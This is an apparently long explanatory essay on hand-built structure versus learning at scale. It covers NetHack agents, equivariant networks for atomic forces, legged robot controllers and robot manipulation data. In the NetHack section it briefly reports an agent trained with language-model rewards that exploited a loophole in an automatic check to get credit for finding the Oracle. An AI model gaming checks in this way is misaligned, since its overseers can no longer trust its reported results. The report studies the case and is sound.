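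Most recent results use a third measure, from BALROG, a set of games for testing language models. According to the research group Epoch AI, BALROG grades NetHack by the highest dungeon level and experience level an agent reaches. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRO-LONG* that BALROG converts these levels into a grade equal to the percentage of human games that were won after reaching them.

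Fox and colleagues let a model use code to search a complete log of its play. The model played the same dungeon five times and kept the log between attempts, which is easier than facing a new dungeon each time. They compared its results with those of other language-model agents, but not with AutoAscend's.

| Agent | What the result measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAscend | Mean in-game score | 8,556 |
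| Best network in Piterbarg and colleagues | Mean in-game score | 1,551 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B with ready-made functions, after training | Mean in-game score, other task settings | 1,016 |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard BALROG agent | BALROG grade, best of five games | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 with a full log | BALROG grade, best first game | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 with a full log | BALROG grade, best game with up to five tries at one dungeon | 40.8% |

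On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack. Kenny reports that it succeeded on its third attempt, after 37,140 game turns, and believes this is the first win by a language model. According to Hambro and colleagues' figures, any win requires a score of at least 12,200, so this game must have beaten AutoAscend's average score.

However, one win in three attempts is hard to compare with an average over thousands of games. The model played a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters and AutoAscend's best. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored over 30,000 in the 2021 challenge, though none won. Ryan and colleagues say that the wins so far, by hand-written bots as well as AI, involved lucky dungeons and easy characters. They count two earlier bot wins, both on an older version of the game. One of those bots won by predicting the game's random numbers.

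Antithesis reports a much higher success rate with a system that finds a winning path within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. The system searches through possible ways to play a given dungeon, guided by a partial description of the task, so its success rate is not comparable with that of agents that get one life. The result still suggests that search can be as powerful in NetHack as in chess when a program can explore many continuations of the same game.

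AutoAscend still has the best average score among the agents tested, but GPT-6 Astra, a language model, has won the game, which AutoAscend never did. Nobody has yet shown how often GPT-6 Astra would win across all the characters. Running both agents on the same few hundred dungeons would settle which plays better.

### More computation, or knowledge from text?

Learned agents may have failed because nobody has used enough computation. Budgets were modest, and even Kakao Brain, which trained from scratch for the 2021 challenge, used only 16 GPUs for each of its policies. Learned agents had also improved nearly fivefold in median score over the previous year's baseline. But computation alone does not solve the problem of feedback. If an agent never wins, playing a thousand times as many games may mostly produce more early deaths, and a reward for in-game score can teach it to stay on the first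 level.

The other explanation is that some knowledge has to come from outside the game, as it does for most human players. AutoAscend's designers supplied it as code, and a language model gets it from text. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an intermediate approach called Motif, which used a language model's ratings of progress in NetHack to reward another agent. That agent was credited with finding a character called the Oracle 40% of the time, far more than researchers expected. It had found a loophole in the automatic check, which accepted other creatures that looked like the Oracle when the agent's character was hallucinating.

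GPT-6 Astra's win supports the idea that text matters, since Kenny let the model consult outside material, including the game's source code. But earlier language models also had plenty of text about NetHack and played badly. With Kenny's hand-built harness, which supplied route-finding and automatic exploration, GPT-5.2's best BALROG score in 37 games was 12.6%. In January 2026 Kenny still thought a carefully handcrafted harness was the way to win. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for tedious jobs, and Kenny neither wrote nor read the code.

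The evidence best fits a combination of the two explanations. Text supplied knowledge that would be very hard to discover by dying repeatedly, and a more capable model could use it. This is consistent with Sutton's view of hand-built structure, because nobody had to write strategies for the winning model. It also fits Rogers's objection that language models still depend on human knowledge through their training data. Training a network without text at AlphaZero's scale would better test whether computation alone could have been enough.

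## Networks with built-in symmetry: what a true prior is worth as data grows

In NetHack, nobody knew how far the hand-written strategies were from ideal play. The value of built-in structure can be measured more cleanly in physics and biology, where some of the assumptions that designers build into networks are exactly true. Researchers can train networks with and without such an assumption and plot the difference in performance against data and computation. These networks make predictions rather than choose actions, but their designers must also decide what to build in.

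### Rotating a molecule

Suppose a network predicts the force on each atom of a water molecule. One hydrogen atom has moved too far to the right of the oxygen, so the force on it points left. If we turn the whole molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the hydrogen is above the oxygen and the force on it points down, with the same strength. A network is equivariant under rotation if its predicted forces always turn with the molecule. In symbols, *f*(*Rx*) = *R f*(*x*), where *x* is the molecule, *R* the rotation and *f* the prediction.

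Designers can build the network entirely from operations that preserve this rule, so that it holds exactly in every orientation, even before training. Alternatively, they can train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match, so that it learns the rule approximately. *Incorporating Symmetry into Deep Dynamics Models for Improved Generalization* (2020) proves that each copy would adjust a perfectly equivariant network in the same way as the original, so the copies would be no use to it.

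Built-in equivariance does limit what a network can represent, but it rules out only wrong answers, so it should not cause the plateau seen in the crossover example. We still need to measure how much it helps and what drawbacks it has.

### Slope and offset

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, measured this on simulated rigid objects that fall and collide. They compared a standard transformer with one that had symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in. Each network had to predict the objects' positions from the two previous moments. The researchers varied the training budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or arithmetic steps, with practically unlimited data.

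They fitted each network's error with a power law, *L* = *F*/*C*^γ, where *C* is the computation. On logarithmic axes, this is a straight line. The slope, γ, determines how fast the error falls as computation grows, and the offset, *F*, sets the line's height. A symmetry that improves only the offset divides the error by the same factor at every budget, while one that makes the slope steeper gives an advantage that grows with scale.

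The fitted laws were:

- standard transformer: *L* = 1.03/*C*^0.268
- equivariant transformer: *L* = 0.14/*C*^0.236

The two exponents agree within their margins of error, so the symmetry had no clear effect on the slope. It did change the offset, and the equivariant network had about half the error of the standard one over the budgets tested. According to the standard network's scaling law, halving its error takes about 13 times as much computation. Taken literally, the two lines would cross near 10²⁷ FLOPs, but that is a hundred million times the largest budget tested, and a small change in either exponent would remove the crossing.

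The results were different when Brehmer and colleagues fixed the budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the equivariant network's lead widened substantially. Training the standard network on transformed copies of the examples closed that gap when it went through the data thousands of times. When there were so many examples that it saw each only once, the copies did not help it learn more from the same computation, and the equivariant network stayed ahead.

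### Proteins and images

Two well-known systems did well with less built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's 2020 program for predicting protein shapes, ended in a structure module that respected rotation exactly. AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced it with a more general module that refines random atom positions and learns about rotation from rotated copies of the training data. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant design. The developers also changed much else, partly to handle DNA, RNA and small molecules, so AlphaFold 3 shows that a leading system can do without the symmetry, but not how much the symmetry had helped. Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, kept AlphaFold 3's approach.

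In image recognition, a network with less built-in structure overtook convolutional networks once it had enough data. Convolutional networks, Brooks's main example of human design, are designed around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. The vision transformer, which Google introduced in 2020, cuts the picture into patches and has to learn most of this. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, and did better when trained on 300 million. But convolution also assumes that nearby pixels matter most, which is only roughly true, so this result doesn't show that learning can beat an exactly true assumption.

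The gap in vision later narrowed. In 2023 Google DeepMind found that convolutional networks could match vision transformers given a similar amount of computation. Even so, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that most of the best vision models are now transformers.

### Does symmetry change the slope for atomic forces?

Quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms are too slow for large simulations, so chemists train networks to approximate them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four network designs on up to 34 million molecules. Unlike Brehmer and colleagues, they found large differences in slope between the designs. The last column below is calculated from the slopes.

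| Network | What it builds in about rotation | Slope | Extra computation to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Nothing | 0.14 | 130 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 15 times |
| eSEN | More detailed directional features that turn with the molecule | 0.40 | 6 times |

The advantage of the more symmetric designs also grew when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time on identical hardware. Adding rotated copies of the data did not help the plain network catch up. In a test with 100 passes through 1% of the data, the copies prevented overfitting but left the slope at 0.14. If these trends continued, leaving out the symmetry would be a greater disadvantage with every increase in scale, the opposite of what Sutton's argument implies.

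Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Position* (2026) reports that NequIP, an equivariant network from 2022, matched or beat the force accuracy of an earlier model on water and ice after training on 133 examples, while the earlier model had used 133,500. This was NequIP's best case, and the two networks differed in ways other than equivariance. A more controlled comparison varied only how much directional information NequIP carried internally. Versions that carried some improved faster with more data than the version that carried none.

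Symmetry may not explain all of the difference between the four designs. GemNet-OC uses only quantities that stay the same when the molecule rotates, yet it had a steeper slope than EGNN, whose vectors rotate with the molecule. GemNet-OC's messages depend on four atoms at a time, so richer geometry probably explains some of its advantage. The plain network may also have been a weak example of its kind. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic design that passes messages between nearby atoms, because ordinary transformers were unstable in their tests. They also kept every model small enough for a single graphics processor.

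Slopes also depend on the training data. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) trained three network designs on between 10,000 and 1.16 million atomic structures, selected in ten ways. Within a single design, changing only the selection method changed the slope by a factor of 1.6 to 2. With two of the methods, an equivariant network trained on 10,000 structures did worse than a simpler one it normally beats. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh gave all four designs the same data, so data selection does not explain their result, but its effect on slopes is a reason not to expect the same ones with other data.

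### Unconstrained networks in 2026

A stronger unconstrained network did much better. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) scaled up PET, a transformer that learns rotational symmetry from data. They compared it on seven sets of molecules with eSEN, which had the steepest slope in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study. PET had a lower energy error on all seven and a lower force error on five. PET made three times as many passes through the data, but each took less computation, and the researchers estimate that the two networks needed about the same computation overall.

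PET's symmetry is only approximate, and this visibly affects some results. When Bigi and colleagues used it to find stable arrangements for about 257,000 crystals, 70% kept their original symmetry by a strict test and 88% by a looser one. They recommend looser tolerances or averaging the predictions over several rotations. They also found that the small errors made little difference for most properties.

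In *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of built-in geometry changes with scale. Their network always had to learn rotational symmetry from data, but they could give it ready-made descriptions of angles and distances. The table shows how removing these descriptions changed its errors.

| Network size | Training molecules | Change in energy error | Change in force error |
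|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million parameters | 4 million | +8% | +10% |
| 85 million parameters | 102 million | −4% | +3% |
| 35 million parameters | 102 million | +15% | +9% |

With the larger network and dataset, the descriptions now slightly worsened energy predictions and only slightly improved force predictions. The smaller network still clearly benefited from them, so the network had to be large enough to make use of the extra data.

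Building in a true symmetry can also build in a false assumption about how much detail the target has. Equivariant networks describe directions with a series of increasingly fine patterns. The computation needed to combine them can grow as the sixth power of the finest level, so designers stop the series early. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on gold crystals with slightly displaced atoms. An equivariant network could not fit the finest patterns in the target when they were too far beyond its cutoff. This sets a minimum error, even though the rotation rule is exact. PET has no such cutoff. It matched or improved on existing models for several properties, including how molecules respond to electric fields, and ran faster.

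### Accuracy and speed

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. An equivariant network usually learns more from each example, especially when examples are few. But it may be slower to train or use, because graphics processors and their software work best on the large, uniform matrix multiplications that ordinary transformers use.

Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised arithmetic steps, but two of their models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time. Their equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, which could cancel most of its 13-fold reduction in computation. For Qu and colleagues, speed was a better reason than accuracy to drop the ready-made geometry. The larger network ran about 3.6 times as fast without it, so a chemist could simulate far more molecular motion in the same time, with a few per cent more force error.

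Better software can change this balance. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* describes new code that combines many of the small operations in equivariant networks into faster ones. It also reports that Nequix, an equivariant network with about 700,000 parameters, rivals much larger models on a materials benchmark. A design that is slow now may therefore become faster with better code, whereas its lower error from the same examples does not depend on the hardware.

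### Should designers leave symmetries out?

Sutton gives two reasons for not building in symmetries. The first, that the world is too complex for people's simple accounts of it, doesn't apply to rotation, because the rule fits in one line and is exactly true. The second, that built-in knowledge makes it harder to use computation, has more support. PET is a leading model without built-in rotational symmetry, and the ready-made geometry in Qu and colleagues' network slowed that network down.

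But PET still builds in other symmetries. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each one. About 20,000 orientations would cover rotation finely enough, and a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles. The order in which a program lists the atoms makes no physical difference either, but 30 neighbouring atoms have about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders. Shifts in position would need even more copies, since a molecule could be anywhere in space. Almost all modern models of atomic forces therefore build in the symmetries for order and position.

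They are also easy to include. A transformer ignores the order of its inputs unless a designer adds position labels, and if a network's only inputs are the distances and directions between atoms, its output cannot depend on where the molecule is. Sutton's advice is therefore reasonable for rotation when data is plentiful, but too broad for symmetries in general. Building in a symmetry is most justified when it holds exactly, is hard to learn and adds little computation.

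Some physicists go further. The writer Michael Nielsen quotes one of them, Kyle Cranmer, as saying that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but can be solved once designers enforce the symmetries. Cranmer suspected that learning the symmetries from data might take exponentially more data and computation.

### Priors for different kinds of text

Language has no known rule as exact as rotation, so a designer cannot simply write down the right assumption. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (November 2026), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used training to find one. A transformer repeatedly passes numbers through a fixed curve, called an activation function. The researchers let training shape these curves for one kind of text, froze them, and trained new models from scratch with them. Only 128 numbers carried over to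 each new model.

In experiments with more than 6,000 small models, the tuned curves helped on all seven datasets, which included web text, children's stories, computer code and mathematics. Most curves tuned on mathematics made models worse at language and code. On mathematics, tuning raised accuracy by 1.3% for models trained on every type of question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% for models that specialised in one type.

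The standard transformer is therefore a compromise between domains, but these results do not justify replacing it in large language models. The models tested had at most 120 million parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the benefit lasts at larger sizes. In their earlier study, tuned designs learned addition two to three times as fast but improved language models only slightly, and standard components ran more efficiently. Training also produced the useful curves without anyone specifying them, which fits Sutton's advice to build in only methods of discovery.

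## Legged robots: from gait generators to policies trained in simulation

Engineers have used training in simulation to remove hand-built structure from walking robots in stages. In older designs, they wrote the gait, the reactions to a stumble and a model of the robot's physics by hand. Many newer robots use a neural network, trained in simulation, that sets a target angle for each joint. But engineers now build some of the knowledge they removed from the controller into the training, and one small part of the old controller remains.

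### Planning with a physical model

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses a robot's movements by predicting their results. The controller contains a simplified physical model, which might treat the body as a single solid block that the feet push against. It uses this model to search for the next few steps and the forces that would best keep the robot upright and on course. It carries out only the start of this plan, then measures where the robot is and plans again. The planning is a form of search, but people write the model and usually the pattern of steps.

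Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how Spot, the company's four-legged inspection robot, chose its steps. In less than a millisecond, Spot made dozens of plans, each with a different series of steps, then scored them and followed the best. It averaged hundreds of hours between falls, and engineers could understand and debug what it did. But the method depends on its model resembling the real world, and the model may be wrong on a greasy floor. When engineers changed the scoring to prevent one kind of fall, they risked making the robot worse in other situations.

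### Adding a learned correction

One way to keep such a controller and still benefit from learning is to add a correction to its output:

*a* = *a*_base(*s*) + *f*(*s*)

In residual reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error how to correct the commands of a base controller, given what it observes. If the base controller commands a knee angle of 30 degrees and the learned correction is 4 degrees, the motor's target is 34 degrees.

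In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) added a learned correction to the base controller of a robot arm that had to push a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. The base controller moved the block towards the gap, and the correction dealt with contact and friction, which are hard to model. Training took less than three hours on the real arm. With the standing blocks straight, the base controller succeeded in all 20 attempts with or without the correction. With the blocks out of line, it succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts on its own and 15 of 20 with the correction.

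The base controller mainly helps learning get started. A robot that begins with random movements may never succeed, as happened with learned agents in NetHack. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) found in *Residual Policy Learning* that learning corrections to an imperfect controller could solve long simulated tasks with infrequent rewards, where reinforcement learning alone failed.

In principle the learned correction can override the base controller, but in practice the robot tends to stay close to the base controller's behavior. One early walking robot learned balance corrections to a fixed leg pattern, and could change its gait only to ones close to that pattern. Hand-written base controllers have become less common in this kind of work. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes a series of systems whose base controller is a network trained on demonstrations.

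### Adjusting a rhythm

Iscen, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Policies Modulating Trajectory Generators*, let the policy change the leg pattern as well as correct it. A trajectory generator is a piece of software that moves each leg around a repeating path. At every moment, their policy set the generator's frequency, stride length and walking height, and added a correction to the resulting leg positions:

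*u* = *u*_tg + *u*_fb

where *u*_tg is the generator's output and *u*_fb is the correction. The generator could not walk forwards by itself, but it did not fall over immediately either. This left so little to learn that a policy with only 77 adjustable numbers could control a small four-legged robot after fewer than 1,000 practice runs. The reward had a single term, for matching the requested speed. Without the generator, the same learning algorithms could not keep up when that speed changed.

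The trained policies usually produced gaits similar to the generator's. Iscen and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it discouraged movements that work only in a simulator.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, used the same idea to take a larger robot, ANYmal, out of the laboratory. The target position of each foot was

*r* = *F*(φ) + Δ*r*

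where φ is the foot's place in its cycle, *F* lifts the foot by up to 20 cm and puts it down again, and Δ*r* is the learned correction. The policy could also speed up or slow down each leg's cycle from a base rate of 1.25 per second, a figure that came from an older hand-designed controller.

Training took about 16 hours on a desktop computer, on simulated ground that was always rigid, but the robot could also walk through mud, snow and running water. It averaged 0.45 metres a second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while a model-based controller averaged 0.20 on both. It also learned to lift a trapped foot higher on the next step, a reflex that engineers had previously written by hand.

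But ANYmal only ever trotted, although it is physically capable of other gaits. Training also gave no extra reward for speeds above 0.6 metres a second, the older controller's top speed. A single gait is unlikely to be best in all conditions. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion*, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2026) trained a robot in 11 gaits and found that each was best for at least one combination of terrain, speed and measure of performance. They still used rhythm generators, which let them specify each gait and compare it with the others.

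Designers sometimes want a generator because it prevents certain movements. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a robotic fish has a generator with a maximum frequency, so its policy cannot make the tail flutter rapidly, however much the simulator rewards fluttering.

### Learning joint targets directly

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues removed the gait generator. Their policy takes the robot's joint positions, its motion and the height of the ground nearby as input, and outputs a target position for every joint. They simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal at once on a single graphics processor. The robots learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground, including stairs, in under 20. Earlier systems for rough ground had taken 12 to 120 hours. The 20-minute run contained about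 147 million decisions, which at 50 per second is roughly 34 days of walking.

The policy always ended up trotting, although no one had specified that gait. Simulated robots climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time. The policy also worked on the real robot, but only at speeds up to 0.6 metres a second, because the robot's map of the ground was imperfect.

These training times show that faster simulation made the generator unnecessary, but not that removing it improved walking. Rudin and colleagues did not train a version with a generator for comparison, and said they were not trying to produce the best possible walker. Later results suggest that older controllers left much of the robots' capability unused. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports learned policies that run at over 5.2 metres a second, more than triple the maximum speed of Spot's default controller. The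 manufacturer may have limited the default speed partly out of caution.

The method has since spread to humanoids. The robot company Figure, in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), describes thousands of simulated robots gathering years of experience in a few hours. Simulation works better for walking than for handling objects, because handling involves more varied contacts that are harder to reproduce.

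### More motion data and larger networks

A reward for walking forwards does little to help a robot learn to dance or get up from the floor. *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need to write a new reward for each skill by training a humanoid to copy recorded human movement. The recording supplies the pose the robot should be in at each moment. The NVIDIA team used 611 hours of motion, including walking, dancing and martial arts, and trained on 128 graphics processors for seven days.

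More data, larger networks and more computation each improved the results. On kinds of movement absent from the training data, increasing the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised the rate of successfully following the recording from 98.0% to 99.6%, a fifth as many failures. On the real robot, the policy completed 123 of 124 movements.

Luo and colleagues also compared SONIC with OpenHomie, a controller whose leg movements were trained specifically to follow a requested speed. In simulated tests at up to 5 metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 98.5% of runs and OpenHomie in 43.0%. Most of the difference came at speeds above about 2 metres a second. SONIC also had the advantage of a separate network that turned each request into a short human-like movement to copy. OpenHomie stopped improving when trained on more than eight graphics processors, while SONIC continued to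 improve. This result is more informative for Sutton's argument because it resembles the plateau he describes, although here researchers had designed a reward for the task rather than a controller.

### What Boston Dynamics uses

In 2024 Boston Dynamics combined the two approaches by adding a learned policy to Spot's model-based controller, to handle the parts of walking that were harder to program. Spot no longer had to run many planners at once, and it fell less often. The company acknowledges that this hybrid largely keeps the limitations of the physical model. When its engineers paired a policy with a different controller that did not assume a regular gait, Spot could climb boxes more than 70 cm high.

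Its humanoid, Atlas, relies more on learning. A 2025 project with the RAI Institute, *Reinforcement Learning Accelerates Humanoid Behavior Production*, trained Atlas to follow human motion, using about 150 million simulator runs for each manoeuvre. In *training a humanoid robot for hard work*, Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi describe how Atlas learned to carry a small fridge for a later demonstration. Training started from a simple animation and rewarded the robot for staying close to it. Atlas practised for millions of simulated hours with fridges weighing 50 to 70 pounds, then moved a real one weighing over 100.

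Atlas, too, still uses some model-based control. In November 2026 Boston Dynamics put the robot on wheels in an experiment that combined classical motor control with whole-body reinforcement learning, according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026). The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026) reports that Atlas landed the jump on its first attempt.

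### The loop that stayed

The policies of Iscen, Lee, Rudin, Luo and their colleagues all leave the last step to a simple hand-written rule, which turns a target position into a turning force, or torque, at the joint:

torque = *k*_p × (target − position) − *k*_d × velocity

The first part acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second like a damper that resists motion. Suppose *k*_p is 80, *k*_d is 2, and a knee at 0.4 radians is moving towards a target of 0.5 at 1 radian a second. The torque is 80 × 0.1 − 2 × 1 = 6 newton-metres. If the knee reaches 0.48 radians at 1.5 radians a second, the torque becomes 80 × 0.02 − 2 × 1.5 = −1.4, so the motor starts to brake before the knee reaches its target.

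SONIC's policy outputs new targets 50 times a second, while a separate program sends commands to the motors 500 times a second. A joint can therefore react to a bump before the policy outputs its next targets.

This loop has probably survived because it takes little to run and barely restricts the policy. The policy can set a target that the joint isn't meant to reach. If the knee is stationary at 0.4 radians, for example, the policy can get 20 newton-metres of torque by setting the target to 0.65. It can get almost any torque the motor can produce this way, so the loop is much closer to a prior than to a limit.

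### Where the knowledge of walking went

Rudin and colleagues' reward has nine terms. Two define the goal, which is to match the requested speed and rate of turn. Two penalise bouncing and tilting of the body, and three penalise rapid joint movement, high torque and abrupt changes of target. The last two penalise collisions and reward longer steps, which the researchers thought looked better.

"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" states that nothing in its reward or actions depends on a particular gait. This is true in the sense that no reward term specifies which legs should move together, but a bonus for long steps still influences how the robot walks. The researchers also had to adjust the weights of the reward terms to remove faults such as a dragging leg. Training Cassie, a two-legged robot, with the same method required an extra reward for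 standing on one foot.

| System | What the policy sets | Reward terms | Other knowledge supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iscen and colleagues | Rhythm and corrections | 1 | Leg pattern |
| Lee and colleagues | Rhythm and corrections | 7 | Leg pattern, graded terrain |
| Rudin and colleagues | Joint targets | 9 | Graded terrain |
| Luo and colleagues | Joint targets | 12 | 611 hours of human motion |

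The number of reward terms rises down the table, but the robots' tasks also get harder, so we can't conclude that each piece of structure removed from a controller requires another term in the reward. Luo and colleagues say their method works "without manual reward engineering", although its reward has seven terms for following the recording and five penalties. Their claim is fair if it means that nobody wrote a separate reward for each skill, since they used the same 12 terms for more than 8,000 kinds of movement.

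Designers also decide what the robot practises. Rudin and colleagues started their robots on easy ground and moved each one to higher steps or steeper slopes when it succeeded. They found this progression essential. They also varied the friction of the ground and pushed the robots every ten seconds, so that the policy would not depend on the exact physics of the simulator. Boston Dynamics made the robot itself easier to simulate accurately by using only two types of motor unit in Atlas's body.

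Brooks would say that people still supply their knowledge in other forms, and for walking he is largely right. But the new forms leave the robot more freedom. A simulated staircase doesn't specify how to climb it, and nobody had to write the reflex that ANYmal learned for a trapped foot. Recorded motion does specify how to move, in great detail, but people can add it in bulk, and SONIC improved as the amount grew. Recorded motion is similar to the human text used to train language models, and Rogers's objection about knowledge hidden in training data applies to both.

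Iscen and colleagues could use a single-term reward that stated only the goal because their generator already contained a gait. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that needs no built-in gait. Its reward covers only the task, while separate constraints keep the robot within its operating limits and a general preference for saving energy determines the gait. Compared with a robot trained on a conventional reward with many terms, the robot crossed similar terrain with 56% less energy for the same weight and distance, and broke the operating limits 96% less often. People still had to choose the limits, but they didn't have to specify how the robot should step.

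A safety limit is no longer guaranteed once it is moved into training. The fish's generator prevents rapid flutter whatever the network has learned. SONIC's reward penalises joints for going outside their permitted range, which makes such movements less likely but not impossible. Its engineers therefore kept a check outside the network that stops the robot if any joint moves too fast. The software then sets *k*_p to 0 and *k*_d to 8, so the joints stop pulling towards a target but still resist motion, and the robot gives way gently instead of going limp.

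## Robot manipulation: engineered modules where data is scarce

Walking robots no longer needed gait generators once simulation gave them years of practice in a few hours. Robots that handle objects lack a comparable supply of practice, and this is the strongest current argument for keeping hand-built structure. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes this argument in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025). He accepts Sutton's conclusion that general methods will eventually outperform hand-built ones, and disagrees only about how soon.

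The leading general method is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has learned from internet text and images, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. These recordings are scarce because they must pair video with the robot's exact movements.

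### The 100,000-year estimate

Goldberg says a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data for a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, which many people had made in under a year by operating robots remotely. At that rate, he says, a general-purpose robot will be ready in 100,000 years.

A rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. If a model learns from 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), each averaging three quarters of a word, a person reading 240 words a minute without stopping would need about 89,000 years to read the same text.

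The estimate shows how large the gap is, but it is a poor forecast. An hour of reading and an hour of robot video contain very different amounts of information. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, especially if it starts with a model that already recognises cups and understands instructions.

The rate of collection is also rising. In November 2025, the robotics company Generalist AI reported in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it had 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of real manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the pace doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

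### Why simulated contact is unreliable

Small errors in a simulator matter more for a hand than for a leg. Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram glass between two fingers. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the real glass is damp and the coefficient is 0.4, each must press with at least 3.7. A policy trained in simulation to press with 3.2 newtons will drop the real glass. Designers can vary the friction during training, as Rudin and colleagues did for walking, but the policy may then learn to squeeze hard enough to crush a paper cup.

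Goldberg points out that the contact between gripper and object keeps changing during a movement, that materials deform slightly, and that friction depends on microscopic variations in the surface. These are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot trained in a realistic-looking simulation can therefore still learn the wrong movements.

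Training robots on internet video avoids the need for a simulator, and YouTube alone holds about 35,000 years of video. But two-dimensional video doesn't show exactly how fingers and objects move in three dimensions, and Goldberg doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover that motion from video in the foreseeable future.

### Engineering first, data later

Goldberg instead proposes collecting data from robots that are already doing paid work. General-purpose robots don't exist yet, so he suggests starting with a narrow job such as sorting packages, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings mostly stay the same.

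Engineers first make the robot reliable enough for a customer to want it, by combining learned models with what Goldberg calls "good old-fashioned engineering". In a sorting robot, a learned model might choose where to grip a package, while conventional software plans a collision-free path and calculates the joint angles needed to follow it. Engineers can test, repair or replace each module separately, so they could swap in learned modules one at a time, much as Stockfish's developers replaced the evaluation and kept the search.

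Developers then deploy the robot, with people on hand for the cases it can't handle, and record what it does. They use the recordings to improve it and to train it for a related job. As the jobs become more varied, the data does too, until there is enough to train a general-purpose robot.

Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages in warehouses and postal facilities. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and collected 22 years of data, some of which helped Ambi move on to stacking them. Goldberg co-founded the company, and the biography with his talk *How to Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) lists him as its chief scientist, so he has a personal interest in the argument. He also cites Waymo's robot taxis, but says he has only been told that they combine learning and engineering this way.

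Ambi's machines take just under seven seconds per package, or handle around 500 an hour, according to the company's figures. Goldberg says they drop a package a few times an hour, which implies a success rate of about 99%. A person is still needed for the rest. *Survey on embodied AI for industry* explains why purely learned systems are hard to use in factories. Data there is expensive to collect, is tied to particular equipment, and contains few examples of the rare failures that matter most. The survey recommends combining limited data with models of the process and knowledge of physics.

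The last step of the proposal is doubtful. Ambi has far more data than the one-year dataset in Goldberg's estimate, but nearly all of it shows robots moving packages, and going from sorting packages to stacking them is a much smaller change than going to cooking. Recordings of an engineered system also show only what that system does. In NetHack, networks trained on a hand-written bot's games never came close to matching the bot's performance. But working robots at least record real successes and failures, which a learner can use to improve on the original controller.

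If the proposal succeeds, hand-built structure will produce the data needed to replace it with learned systems. Sutton's worry about lock-in still applies, because a company with a profitable modular system may be slow to replace it.

### The debate at ICRA

In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a debate at ICRA, a leading robotics conference, on whether data will solve robotics and automation. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the arguments in *Data will solve robotics and automation*, and MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes what each speaker said.

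Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for learning from data. Rus said that physical models work well in controlled settings but their assumptions fail elsewhere, and that nobody can derive a task like folding laundry from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that had learned to core and slice apples of varying size and firmness. As its training data grew to cover more tasks, it began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers used to program by hand.

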